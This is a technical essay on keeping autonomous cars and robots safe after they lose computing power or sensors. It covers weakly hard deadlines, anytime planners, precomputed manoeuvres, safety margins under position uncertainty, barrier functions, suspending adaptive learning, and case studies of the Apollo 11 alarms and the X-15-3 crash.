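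*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) proposes temporarily relaxing what the system must achieve. For example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must regain sight of it within 5 s of losing it. In murky water, the software might extend this limit to 15 s, which allows a slower descent, and restore the 5 s limit when the water clears. The software solves an optimisation problem during the mission so that it relaxes each requirement no more than necessary. This suits a vehicle with working computers and poor visibility, but it is a poor fit for compute degradation because solving the problem can take unpredictably long.

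### How many deadlines the car may miss

A limit on the average share of missed deadlines doesn't prevent long runs of misses. For example, a 1% limit over 10,000 cycles permits 100 misses in a row, which at 100 ms per cycle is 10 s without a new command. Engineers therefore use "weakly hard" rules, which permit at most m misses in any k consecutive deadlines.

The earlier lane example, where the car has 0.35 m of room on each side at the roadworks, shows how to choose m and k. The steering halves the error in each step and disturbances add up to 0.1 m, so the error settles within 0.2 m. If a missed deadline leaves the car without a correction and the error grows by up to 0.1 m, one miss can bring the error to 0.3 m, which is safe, but two in a row can bring it to 0.4 m, which is not.

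Single misses can also be too frequent. Let e be the error after a miss. If two successful corrections follow, the error falls to 0.25e + 0.15, and the next miss adds another 0.1 m. In the worst case, this repeats until

e = 0.25e + 0.25

which gives 0.33 m and just fits. With only one correction between misses, the error reaches 0.4 m. The car may therefore miss at most one deadline in any three. In an ordinary lane with 0.8 m of room, it could miss five in a row and still have 0.1 m to spare.

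These limits depend on what the steering does after a miss. If the wheels stay at the last commanded angle, the car may turn away from its path, and the error will grow faster than 0.1 m per step.

### Algorithms that always hold an answer

An anytime algorithm produces a rough answer quickly and improves it until time runs out. Suppose a car's path planner has 12 ms, and each pass takes 3 ms and halves the gap between its path and the best possible one. After four passes, about 6% of the original gap remains. At half capacity, each pass takes 6 ms, so the planner completes only two and 25% of the gap remains, but the car still has a path to follow.

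A planner that is stopped early must still give the car a safe path. Many optimisation methods start with a path that cuts through an obstacle and correct it later, so the planner should keep the best path that has passed the collision check and return that one.

Perception networks can work in a similar way if they have early exits, which are extra outputs partway through the network. A 50 ms network might give a rough list of objects after 18 ms and a better one at the end. The software can start the network without estimating how much time is available, which it would have to do before choosing a separate small model. But the rough list has the same weakness as the small model's output, and developers have to measure its detection range separately.

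Controllers that plan several steps ahead often limit how much they compute per cycle. *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics Active Set SQP Parametric Pathfollowing* (Kungurtsev, 2026) describes a standard method that makes one correction per measurement, starting from the previous solution. This works because consecutive problems normally differ only slightly. After a sudden loss of sensing, they may differ much more, and one correction may not be enough.

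Kungurtsev's own method runs several versions of the correction in parallel and chooses among the results once each version has finished or the software has stopped it. In simulation, it controlled a drone and a robot arm that picks up and places objects, but it doesn't yet run in real time for the full arm problems. These controllers use conventional optimisation, not learned models, but the result shows that some planners have little spare computing time even before a processor slows down.

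### Exchanging memory for computing time

Pre-verified patterns suit compute degradation because engineers do the heavy computation beforehand. For example, Majumdar and Tedrake's funnels for a ground vehicle each took minutes to compute but only about a millisecond to check in simulation.

Precomputing manoeuvres uses more memory and reduces flexibility. Suppose a library stores a braking manoeuvre for every combination of 30 speeds, 10 latencies, 4 levels of grip and 5 position error bounds. That makes 6,000 versions, or 12 MB at 2 kB each. If verifying one version takes a minute, verifying them all takes 100 hours. Covering ten road slopes as well would raise this to 120 MB and 1,000 hours, about six weeks. Memory is cheap, so verification time is the tighter limit, although several computers can share the work.

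The car must also round its situation to the nearest stored case on the cautious side. At 14.2 m/s with a latency of 0.9 s, it needs 38.0 m to stop, but if the library has entries only for 14 and 15 m/s, it must use the 15 m/s entry and keep 41.6 m clear. The extra 3.6 m may rule out a gap that the car could have used safely.

Some checks have to run live because their answers depend on the moment:

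- whether the estimated position and speed, including their error bounds, are within the pattern's start conditions
- whether the region the car will sweep through is free of obstacles
- whether the working sensors still supply what the pattern needs, and whether the last confirmation has expired
- whether the measured latency and grip are within the pattern's limits
- whether the car is following the planned path once the pattern has started

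Latency checks are particularly important after compute degradation. In the example schedule, the monitor and the collision checker perform these checks. Together they take 40 ms at half capacity, so both tasks stay in the reduced schedule.

### The Apollo 11 landing alarms

On 20 July 1969, the guidance computer of Apollo 11's lunar module became overloaded during its descent to the Moon. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter from the group that developed the software, lists five alarms, at about 316, 356, 552, 578 and 594 s after the powered descent began. The letter traces the overload to a rapid stream of requests to update counters.

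The requests came from the interface to the rendezvous radar, which the landing didn't need. They used about 13% of the computer's time (Eyles, 2004, *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*). Peter Adler, who like Eyles worked on the software, gives a different cause in the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, recalling that wrongly set switches made the computer schedule repeated jobs to process radar data that didn't exist. The letter is probably more reliable, since its writers investigated the alarms within about two weeks and Adler was working from memory.

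The first alarm came around the time the computer also began processing landing radar readings, according to MIT News. Each job reserved temporary storage and released it on finishing. Because the computer had less time for each job, new jobs started faster than old ones ended, until no storage was left. Alarms 1202 and 1201 each meant that a different kind of storage had run out.

The designers had allowed for some overload. According to a passage from the NASA book *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, reposted by Apollo Explorer, managers insisted on at least 10% spare capacity in the computer's memory, and the landing used it up. The example car has a similar reserve, with 11% of its processor to spare, but a 13% loss of processor capacity would exceed it and stretch the car's 89 ms schedule to 102 ms.

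According to Adler, quoted in ITPro Today's *Computer Glitch Almost Stopped the Eagle from Landing*, the computer restarted with each alarm and resumed only the important work, such as steering the descent engine and running the astronauts' display and keyboard. Fred Martin, another of the developers, writes in the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal that the computer dropped the lowest-priority jobs, "perhaps a display refresh". The restarts didn't remove the source of the overload, so the backlog built up again, and the last alarm came only 16 s after the one before.

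The landing succeeded. Martin rejects the criticism that a "software error" nearly forced the crew to abort. He argues that the system worked as designed and saved the flight, because the computer would have run out of time if it had tried to run every scheduled task. He is defending his own team's work, but the outcome supports him, since the engine steering continued through five restarts. Steve Bales, a flight controller in Houston, still had to decide during the descent that the alarms were tolerable. New Horizons could respond to its overload by stopping work and waiting for instructions, but a descending lander had to keep steering.

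## Widening safety margins

Dropping less important work keeps braking and steering commands on time, but the illustrative car still has a shorter sensing range, a slower response and a less accurate position estimate than before the loss, so it needs larger safety margins. The shorter range lowers its speed limit, the slower response adds to the distance it must keep clear, and the larger bound on position error adds clearance on every side.

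### The highest speed the car can stop from

The car can stop for a stationary obstacle if its sight S covers the stopping distance plus the position error bound e:

vτ + v²/2a + e ≤ S

Solving for the speed gives

v = √(a²τ² + 2a(S − e)) − aτ

With 25 m of sight, a 1.0 m error bound, 0.9 s of latency and braking at 4 m/s², the highest speed at which the system can stop in time is √(12.96 + 192) − 3.6 = 10.7 m/s, or about 39 km/h. Applying the losses one at a time shows how much each lowers this speed.

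| What has changed | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (80 m of sight, 0.3 s latency, 0.2 m error) | 24.1 m/s |
| Error bound grows to 1.0 m | 24.0 m/s |
| Latency grows to 0.9 s | 21.9 m/s |
| Sight falls to 25 m | 12.9 m/s |
| All three | 10.7 m/s |

Restoring only the car's normal latency would raise the limit from 10.7 to 12.7 m/s, while restoring only its normal position error would raise it to 10.9 m/s.

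The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary and the road has enough grip. If a wet road halves the available braking to 2 m/s², the limit falls to 8.2 m/s. On a dry single-lane road, where an oncoming vehicle needs half the visible distance to stop, the limit falls to 6.6 m/s.

### Relying on the last full view

The car is travelling at 15 m/s at the moment of sensor loss. It covers 13.5 m before the brakes act and another 13.8 m while slowing to 10.7 m/s, a total of 27.3 m. It can now see only 25 m ahead, so it depends on what its sensors detected before the loss.

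The car depends on a longer stretch of clear road, because it can't stop within its sight until it has slowed down. Braking to a standstill takes 41.6 m, or 42.6 m with the error bound, and the road must have been clear to that distance in the last full view. If detection and switching take another 0.6 s, as in the earlier handover example, the car travels 9 m further, for a total of 51.6 m. The undamaged sensors reached 80 m, so on an open road they would have covered this distance.

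The car's last view before the sensor loss goes out of date quickly. The car can sense the far end of the 51.6 m stretch again once it is 25 m away, about 1.8 s after the loss. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.7 m, a cyclist at 5 m/s covers 9 m, and a car at 15 m/s covers 27 m. The last view must have shown that nobody within those distances could enter the lane. Checking 2.7 m of pavement is easy, but a building often hides the last 27 m of a side street. To handle a sudden loss safely near such a junction, the car has to approach it more slowly while everything still works.

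### Following another vehicle

A car behind a moving vehicle needs less room than one facing a wall, because the vehicle ahead also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned this into a formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It is part of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, a set of rules that define when a car is driving safely. The minimum following distance is

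d = vρ + ½gρ² + (v + gρ)²/2b − w²/2B

Here v is the speed of the following car, w is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time. The model assumes that the following car may accelerate at up to g during its response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The table uses invented but plausible values of g = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Both vehicles travel at the same speed.

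| Situation | Response time 0.3 s | Response time 0.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 20.9 m | 35.5 m |
| 15 m/s, with acceleration forbidden (g = 0) | 18.6 m | 27.6 m |
| 10.7 m/s | 12.1 m | 22.8 m |

Tripling the response time at 15 m/s adds 14.6 m to the safety margin, although the car covers only 9 m in the extra 0.6 s at constant speed. The rest comes from assuming that the car accelerates during the response time, so it may start braking from 16.8 m/s. A degraded mode that forbids acceleration reduces the margin by about 8 m, provided the car wasn't already accelerating when the loss happened.

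At 15 m/s, the car with slow computers should stay at least 27.6 m behind the vehicle ahead, which is beyond its sensing range. At 10.7 m/s, the minimum distance falls to 22.8 m, which just fits within that range when the 1.0 m error bound is added.

The formula takes the two speeds as known. If the vehicle ahead is really travelling at 14 m/s when the car measures 15 m/s, the car needs 1.8 m more than it calculates. The formula also relies on the vehicle ahead slowing gradually. If that vehicle swerves and reveals a stationary lorry, the last term drops to zero, and the distance needed at 10.7 m/s rises from 22.8 m to 30 m. Forbidding acceleration reduces this to 23.9 m, which is the ordinary stopping distance.

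### Barrier functions with an uncertain position

In continuous time, the barrier rule that a filter uses to limit how fast the spare room h may shrink is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and its controller sets the speed u directly. The spare room h is the distance to the wall, which shrinks at the rate u, so the rule becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second and the wall 9 m away, the robot may drive at up to 4.5 m/s. If its state estimate puts the wall at 10 m, the filter allows 5 m/s. If that 1 m error persists, the estimate still shows 1 m of room when the robot touches the wall, and the filter allows 0.5 m/s.

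Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term that grows with the error bound ε:

dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −αh

The filter calculates h and dh/dt from the estimate. The three constants are upper bounds on how much one unit of estimation error can distort each part of the calculation. L₁ applies to the effect of the system's own motion on h, L₂ to the term αh, and L₃ to the effect of the command. In the wall example, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals α, so the rule becomes u ≤ α(h − ε). The robot then treats the wall as 1 m closer than estimated and drives at 4.5 m/s.

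L₃ matters when the error changes what a command does. If a car's heading is uncertain, a hard turn meant to avoid an obstacle could bring it closer, so the rule penalises large commands. With no error, ε is zero and the rule reduces to the ordinary barrier rule. If ε is too large, there may be states in which no command satisfies the rule. Dean and colleagues calculate the largest tolerable error for each state and propose collecting more camera training data where that limit is small.

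The test used a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, with a camera model trained on 800 images. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe range of tilt and tilt rate, while the robust one kept it inside. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the proof didn't strictly cover that run.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* reports the first hardware test, in which a Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stay within 2 m of its origin. It estimated its position with a stereo camera, and the researchers set the error bound at 0.4 m after comparing the camera with a more accurate tracking system. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed inside the limit but the true position crossed it after 6.7 s. With the robust filter, both stayed inside. The test demonstrates the problem clearly,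 but the camera was healthy. If it had frozen, its error could have exceeded 0.4 m, and the guarantee would have ended without warning.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object to this dependence on a bound set in advance. They also show that a measurement-robust barrier function may not exist where an ordinary one does. Their alternative omits ε and adds a term that grows with the command's influence on h, so the filter requires a larger margin where an error in the command would do the most damage. The system stays in its original safe set if the estimation error is small, and otherwise in a larger set that extends past the safe boundary by an amount that depends on the error.

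After sensor loss, a limited violation of the safety boundary is preferable to a guarantee that vanishes once the error passes 0.4 m. A car that strays 20 cm over a line has a better chance of avoiding a crash than one whose behaviour has no limit. However, the new function is guaranteed to exist only if commands have no upper limit, and braking is limited. The evidence also comes only from simulations of a Segway and a one-variable system.

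### Adjusting the margin during the run

A fixed margin has to be large enough for the worst conditions, so it is too large the rest of the time. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that recalculates the margin in every control cycle. It takes the current error bound from the position estimator, samples possible true states within that bound, and checks how much the command would change if each were correct. It then chooses the margin that keeps the inflated set as small as possible.

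The test used a tracked robot that followed a winding path around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the uncertainty of that estimate changed as it drove.

| Margin | Result | Time deviating from the path |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fell off the platform and tipped over at 24 s | 26.0 s |
| Fixed | Safe, but braked early and strayed further | 35.8 s |
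| Larger near a boundary, whatever the uncertainty | Broke the safety limit | 26.3 s |
| Adjusted to the current uncertainty | Safe and closest to the path | 16.6 s |

The margin that depended only on distance to the boundary was safe in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but it failed on the real robot because the uncertainty varied. Most experiments in this field use a constant simulated error, and this failure is a good reason to distrust their results.

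The method has two weaknesses that matter after a loss. First, it used 13 ms of each 20 ms control cycle on the robot's computer. At half capacity it would need 26 ms, so compute degradation could stop the robot from adjusting its margin when that matters most. A fixed margin, calculated beforehand for degraded operation, is a reasonable substitute. Second, the error bound comes from the estimator's own 95% confidence interval. Even if the interval is well calibrated, the true position lies outside it 5% of the time, and an estimator that accepts data from a misaligned sensor may produce a narrow interval around a wrong position.

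### One estimate for each possible fault

All these methods assume that the true state lies within some distance of a single estimate. In *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks*, Zhang, Li and Clark instead keep several estimates. Each one leaves out the sensors that one fault from a list would affect, so if any fault on the list occurs, at least one estimate is unaffected. The controller looks for a command that satisfies the barrier rule for every estimate.

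Suppose three estimates place the example car 0.3 m left of the lane's centre, 0.2 m left, and 0.5 m right. If the car has 0.8 m to spare on each side when centred, it can safely move up to 0.5 m to the left or 0.3 m to the right, whichever estimate is correct. It doesn't have to identify the failed sensor first, so detection causes no delay.

This fails when the estimates are far apart. If one places the car 1.2 m too far left and another 1.2 m too far right, the car can't steer both ways. To resolve such conflicts, Zhang and colleagues use a threshold to exclude outlying estimates and relax their constraints. This exclusion is a form of fault detection, and it could discard the correct estimate if several sensors share the same error. The method also needs an estimator for every fault it covers. For a car with 13 sensors, covering each single-sensor failure takes 13 estimators, and covering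 every pair takes another 78.

In one simulation, a wheeled robot had two sensors for each position coordinate. After one second, an attacker added 2 to one of the readings. A comparison controller detected the fault but entered the forbidden region because the diagnosis took too long. The fault-tolerant controller stayed out and reached its goal. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the comparison controller used no barrier function after detecting the fault. A second test, on a model of a Boeing 747 with failing rudder servos, is fairer because both controllers used barrier functions. The detect-then-respond controller exceeded the limit on the aircraft's turning rate, while the fault-tolerant one stayed within it. However, that test involved failed actuators, so it provides little evidence about sensor faults.

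The guarantee for sensor faults is a minimum probability of staying safe for a given time. That minimum shrinks exponentially as the time grows, so the guarantee is more useful for a short stopping maneuver than for continuing a journey.

### How error grows without position fixes

The example car's error bound jumped to 1.0 m at once. More often, the error grows gradually after the vehicle loses the satellite signals or lane markings that correct its position. It then relies on dead reckoning, estimating its position by adding up its movements as in the blind stop, so its errors accumulate. Daş and colleagues note that the same happens to robots and drones that navigate by camera and motion sensors between position fixes.

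The growth depends on the type of error. A constant heading error θ pushes the vehicle sideways in proportion to distance. If the sensor that measures turning has a constant error b, the heading itself drifts, and the sideways error grows with the square of time:

e(t) = e₀ + v(θt + ½bt²)

Suppose a car driving at 10.7 m/s loses its position fixes when its error bound is 0.2 m. Its heading could be wrong by 0.5° and its measured turning rate by 0.1° per second. An ordinary lane leaves 0.8 m on each side of the car, and its guaranteed clearance shrinks as follows.

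| Time since the last fix | Distance travelled | Error bound | Guaranteed room on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 s | 21 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 4 s | 43 m | 0.7 m | 0.1 m |
| 5.5 s | 59 m | 1.0 m | None |

The margin grows but the lane does not widen, so after 4.4 s, or 48 m, no room is left. The car needs part of that distance to stop, so it has to begin braking within about 23 m. At roadworks with a lane only 2.6 m wide, it would have 15 m in total. It should therefore stop before the roadworks, while it still has room, unless it gets a new position fix.

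Slowing down shortens the distance the car can travel before its margin fills the lane. At 5 m/s it gets only 39 m, because the turning error has longer to build up over each metre. A vehicle with short sensor range and no position fixes therefore has to drive slowly to stop for obstacles, but doing so reduces how far it can travel in its lane. Measuring the distance to the lane edge directly, for example with a short-range sensor pointed at the kerb, removes this conflict because the error in that measurement doesn't accumulate.

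### When margins leave no permitted move

If the margins grow large enough, every move breaks some condition and the controller freezes. The example car is 1.9 m wide and needs 1.0 m on each side to allow for its error, a total of 3.9 m, so it has no permitted path along a 3.5 m lane at any speed. Freezing can be the right response, but it can also leave a car stopped in traffic to guard against a very unlikely error.

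Adding up worst cases is one way margins become too wide. After 4 s without fixes, the 0.7 m bound assumes that all three errors are at their limits and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.45 m, is more realistic. But that is a likely error, so using it gives up the guarantee. It is also unsafe after a collision, which could misalign several sensors in the same direction.

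A controller can also freeze because its filter ignores some of the available actions. On the concrete platform, Daş and colleagues tried an ordinary barrier function that could ensure safety only by changing the robot's speed. The robot stopped at the first obstacle and stayed there, although it could have steered around it.

van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, tackles freezing in narrow gaps. The work is a master's thesis and claims to reduce conservatism by up to 68.5%. It changes the measurement-robust method in three ways. The error bound varies with location, so the robot keeps a smaller margin where its sensors work well. The constants L₁ to L₃ come from a map of the robot's surroundings, so an extreme value far away doesn't enlarge the margin here. Finally, when the robot makes little progress near an obstacle,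 a supervisor ignores the most extreme of these values and lowers the speed limit. It reverses both changes when the robot has more room.

The simulated robot was 1 m square. Van Dolderen measured conservatism as the free width the robot needed beyond its own size, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Narrow gaps | Cluttered area | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust, fixed error bound | 0.97 m | 1.08 m | No |
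| Error bound that varies with location | 0.45 m | 0.41 m | No |
| Full method | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | Yes |

The 68.5% reduction is from 1.08 m to 0.34 m. Most of it comes from the location-dependent error bound, which doesn't weaken the safety proof if the bound is correct. The supervisor accounts for the rest, but using it gives up the guarantee, because Van Dolderen proves worst-case safety only when the software ignores none of the extreme values. In tests of the supervisor's settings, the software used on average the 85th to 95th percentile of these values, so the proof did not cover at least part of each run. No run ended in a collision, but with so few runs this is weak evidence.

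The error bound also provides less confidence than the 99.7% stated in the thesis. The bound is three standard deviations of the sensor noise, which covers 99.7% of errors along one axis. For a position on a flat surface, the chi-square formula gives e^(−4.5), so up to 1.1% of estimates fall outside the bound. At 50 cycles a second, that could happen about every two seconds.

For a damaged vehicle, the most important result may be the test with noisier sensors. Raising the maximum noise by half increased the necessary free width from 0.34 m to 0.51 m, and the robot no longer reached its goal. The method lets a robot with good sensors pass through tight gaps, but after a sensor loss the robot may freeze, as it does with the older methods. Reducing a margin because the robot has stalled is also risky because a stall near an obstacle may mean either that the margin is too cautious or that the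 robot can't tell whether it fits. The lower speed makes a mistake less harmful, but the remaining risk is much less acceptable for a car passing a cyclist than for a warehouse robot touching a shelf.

### How air traffic controllers manage without radar

Air traffic control has long had fixed margins for lost sensing. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization sets them in *Procedures for Air Navigation Services: Air Traffic Management* (2016). With radar, controllers normally keep aircraft at the same height at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart, or 3 where the radar is good enough. Without radar, they use procedural separation, which relies on pilots' position reports and the time between aircraft.

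| Two aircraft on the same route at the same height | Minimum | Distance at 480 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Radar working | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| No radar, frequent checks of position and speed possible | 10 minutes | 80 nautical miles |
| No radar, basic case | 15 minutes | 120 nautical miles |

The minimum is therefore 16 to 24 times as large. As in the Mobileye formula, it shrinks if the aircraft in front is faster. In some situations it falls to 5 minutes if the difference in speed is at least 20 knots, and to 3 minutes for 40 knots. The normal vertical minimum, 1,000 ft in much of the airspace that airliners use, doesn't change, because it depends on the altimeters in the aircraft rather than on radar.

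Controllers can't create an 80-mile gap immediately when the radar fails, because slowing one aircraft by 40 knots would take nearly two hours to widen a 5-mile gap that far. The rules instead require controllers to plot the aircraft they had identified, establish procedural separation and, if necessary, limit the traffic entering the area. If they can't establish procedural separation immediately, they may temporarily separate aircraft by half the normal vertical minimum, or 500 ft where the minimum is 1,000 ft.

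This is a sensible compromise, because a small vertical separation that the aircraft can still measure is safer than a large horizontal one that nobody can confirm. The example car can't change height, but it can do the equivalent by slowing down based on its last full view of the road. Air traffic controllers can also limit incoming traffic so that new aircraft don't fill the space they are trying to create. A single car can't keep other drivers from pulling into the longer gap in front of it as it slows, which forces it to slow down again.

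## Suspending learning during the incident

The example car's wider margins depend on its controller responding in a known way. Many controllers adjust themselves, for instance to correct for a headwind. An adjustment based on faulty data can make those margins too small. The steering rule in the earlier lane example halves the tracking error in each step, which keeps it within 0.2 m. If learning weakened the rule until it removed only a tenth of the error per step, the limit would rise to 0.1/0.1 = 1.0 m, more than the 0.8 m of room in an ordinary lane, and the proof behind the steering pattern would no longer apply. A cautious designer therefore stops the learning as soon as the monitor detects a loss.

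### What to freeze and what to keep updating

A controller stores some values that describe the present, such as the car's position, and others learned from past experience, such as the weights of a neural network. Values that describe the present go out of date within seconds. At 10.7 m/s, a position frozen for one second is 10.7 m wrong. Learned values normally change slowly, so freezing them for a few minutes does little harm.

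| Value | During the incident | Result of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network weights | Freeze | Bad images from one camera change how the network interprets every camera |
| Adaptive controller gains | Freeze, or restore verified values | The controller leaves the range that engineers checked |
| Learned map | Freeze, and keep new observations in a temporary list | The map stores kerbs and signs up to 1.0 m out of place |
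| Alarm thresholds | Freeze | The fault's errors start to count as normal, and the alarm stops |
| State estimate and its error bound | Keep updating from the sensors that still work | The car steers by an old picture of the road |

Learned alarm thresholds are easy to overlook when suspending learning. A monitor that learns a sensor's noise level will raise its estimate, and with it the alarm threshold, when the sensor becomes erratic. In the earlier positioning example, doubling the expected noise from 0.3 m to 0.6 m allowed a 1.2 m disagreement to pass without an alarm.

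Tyre grip is a borderline case, because the car learns it from experience but must also react at once to ice. One solution is to let the car lower its grip estimate after a skid during an incident, but not raise it, even after a run of good readings.

### How a stuck sensor changes the controller

An adaptive controller measures its own error and changes its parameters to reduce it. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the method to the 1950s, when designers wanted autopilots that could cope with a wide range of flying conditions. A simple version is

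θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηeₖ

where θ is the parameter, e is the error and η is the learning rate.

Suppose the example car has slowed to 10 m/s, and its controller adds a learned correction θ to the speed it commands. A headwind slows the car by 0.2 m/s, so the error e starts at 0.2 m/s. With η at 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error. At ten updates a second, about 90% of the initial error is gone after 2.2 s.

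Now suppose there is no wind, but the speed sensor sticks at 9.8 m/s. The error stays at 0.2 whatever the controller does. Each update adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to θ, so θ rises by 0.2 every second and reaches 6 after 30 s. If the motors deliver the commanded speed, the car passes its speed limit of 10.7 m/s after 3.5 s and is travelling at 16 m/s after 30 s, while the sensor still shows 9.8. At 16 m/s it needs 46.4 m to stop but can see only 25 m.

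Engineers call this parameter drift. It can get progressively worse if the controller also learns how strongly the car responds to commands. Because the reading never changes, the controller learns that extra power has no effect and commands even more power.

Slower computation can also make adaptation unstable, even with perfect sensors. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that an influential adaptation rule from 1958 could become unstable when there was enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. The example car's latency rises from 0.3 s to 0.9 s, which adds this kind of lag, so adaptation that was stable before the loss may not be stable afterwards.

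### Dead zones, bounds and freezing

A dead zone ignores errors below a set size, and a bound keeps the parameter within a fixed range. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) describes both as effective ways to protect adaptive controllers against disturbances and sensor noise. A full freeze stops every update. The table shows how each would apply to the stuck speed sensor 30 s after the fault.

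| Protection | θ | True speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 16.0 m/s | 46.4 m |
| Dead zone of 0.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 m/s | 46.4 m |
| Dead zone of 0.3 | 0 | 10.0 m/s | 21.5 m |
| Bound of 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 m/s | 23.2 m |
| Freeze 0.3 s after the fault | 0.06 | 10.1 m/s | 21.7 m |

The dead zone works only if it is wider than the false error. If the sensor had stuck at 9.5 m/s, the error of 0.5 m/s would exceed the dead zone of 0.3 m/s, and θ would reach 15 after 30 s. The dead zone also prevents a healthy car from correcting real errors smaller than 0.3 m/s.

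Dead zones are better suited to ordinary noise, which can cause drift even without a fault. In *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023), Chee, Oveissi and colleagues flew a quadcopter whose controller gains drifted. Its pitch oscillated rapidly, but it followed its route about as well as it did with the drift under control, so the problem didn't show in its path. All three dead zones they tested suppressed the oscillation, and the simplest, which ignores small errors and passes larger ones unchanged, produced the least drift.

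A bound limits the damage from errors of any size, but someone has to choose it. In *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017), a bound prevented drift in experiments, but the researchers had no well-defined procedure for setting it. They suggest running tests without a bound to see how far the parameters normally move. For the example car, the stopping distance provides a firmer basis for the choice, since any bound up to 0.7 keeps the car within its limit of 10.7 m/s.

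Another remedy, leakage, pulls the parameter back towards its starting value. If each update also removed 4% of θ, the drift would stop at 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) warn in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* that this type of remedy can leave a permanent bias. A healthy car that needed a correction of 0.3 would get only 0.21.

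Paredes Salazar and Goel prefer to freeze the controller's parameters once it is performing well. They tested this on an aluminium beam, using one shaker to vibrate it and another, driven by the controller, to counteract the vibration. Without the freeze, the controller reduced the vibration but then got worse, because the small vibrations that remained carried little information and the updates began to follow noise. With the freeze, it continued to perform well.

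One performance-based rule freezes learning when measured vibration is low and restarts it when the measurement rises. After a sensor fault, this is the opposite of what is needed, because a sensor that became noisy would restart learning. The monitor's assessment of the sensors therefore has to override any performance-based rule.

Freezing learning works only if the monitor detects the stuck sensor, whereas a bound on the parameters limits drift even if the monitor misses it. Designers therefore have good reason to use both. They should also save the parameters regularly, because a freeze preserves whatever the controller learned between the start of the fault and the alarm.

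### The loss of X-15-3

X-15-3, the third of the American X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. The aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

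The MH-96 adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly the control surfaces respond to an error. The gain must be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain in thick air can make the aircraft oscillate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, then kept the oscillation below a set size. The engineers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance.

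The method assumed that any such oscillation came from the control loop. Electrical noise could produce a similar signal, causing the MH-96 to lower the gain even though the air hadn't changed. In one instance, performance became so poor that the pilot switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. Large commands from the pilot could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, so the gain rose too high.

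Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | A B-52 releases the aircraft at 45,000 ft |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports malfunction lights |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to manual control of the steering rockets |
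| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the control surfaces rapidly from limit to limit |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

According to NASA's accounts, this final oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but the accounts differ on how much the controller was to blame. NASA's short public history says the adaptive system caused the oscillation. *X-15 in flight*, an Edwards Air Force Base photo caption, quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

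Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's design as one of several contributing factors. They say the arcing equipment precipitated the accident and management hadn't required environmental tests of it. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for failing to alert Adams to possible control problems and false data. A flight controller told him he was in "real good shape" 36 s before he reported the spin. The evidence indicates Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission earlier.

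*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise emphasises the combination of power, control and instrument failures with a poorly designed interface. This broader explanation is more convincing because the disturbance had stopped 44 s before the oscillation began, and the aircraft had already spun by then. The adaptive system, working as designed, was still the last link in the causal chain.

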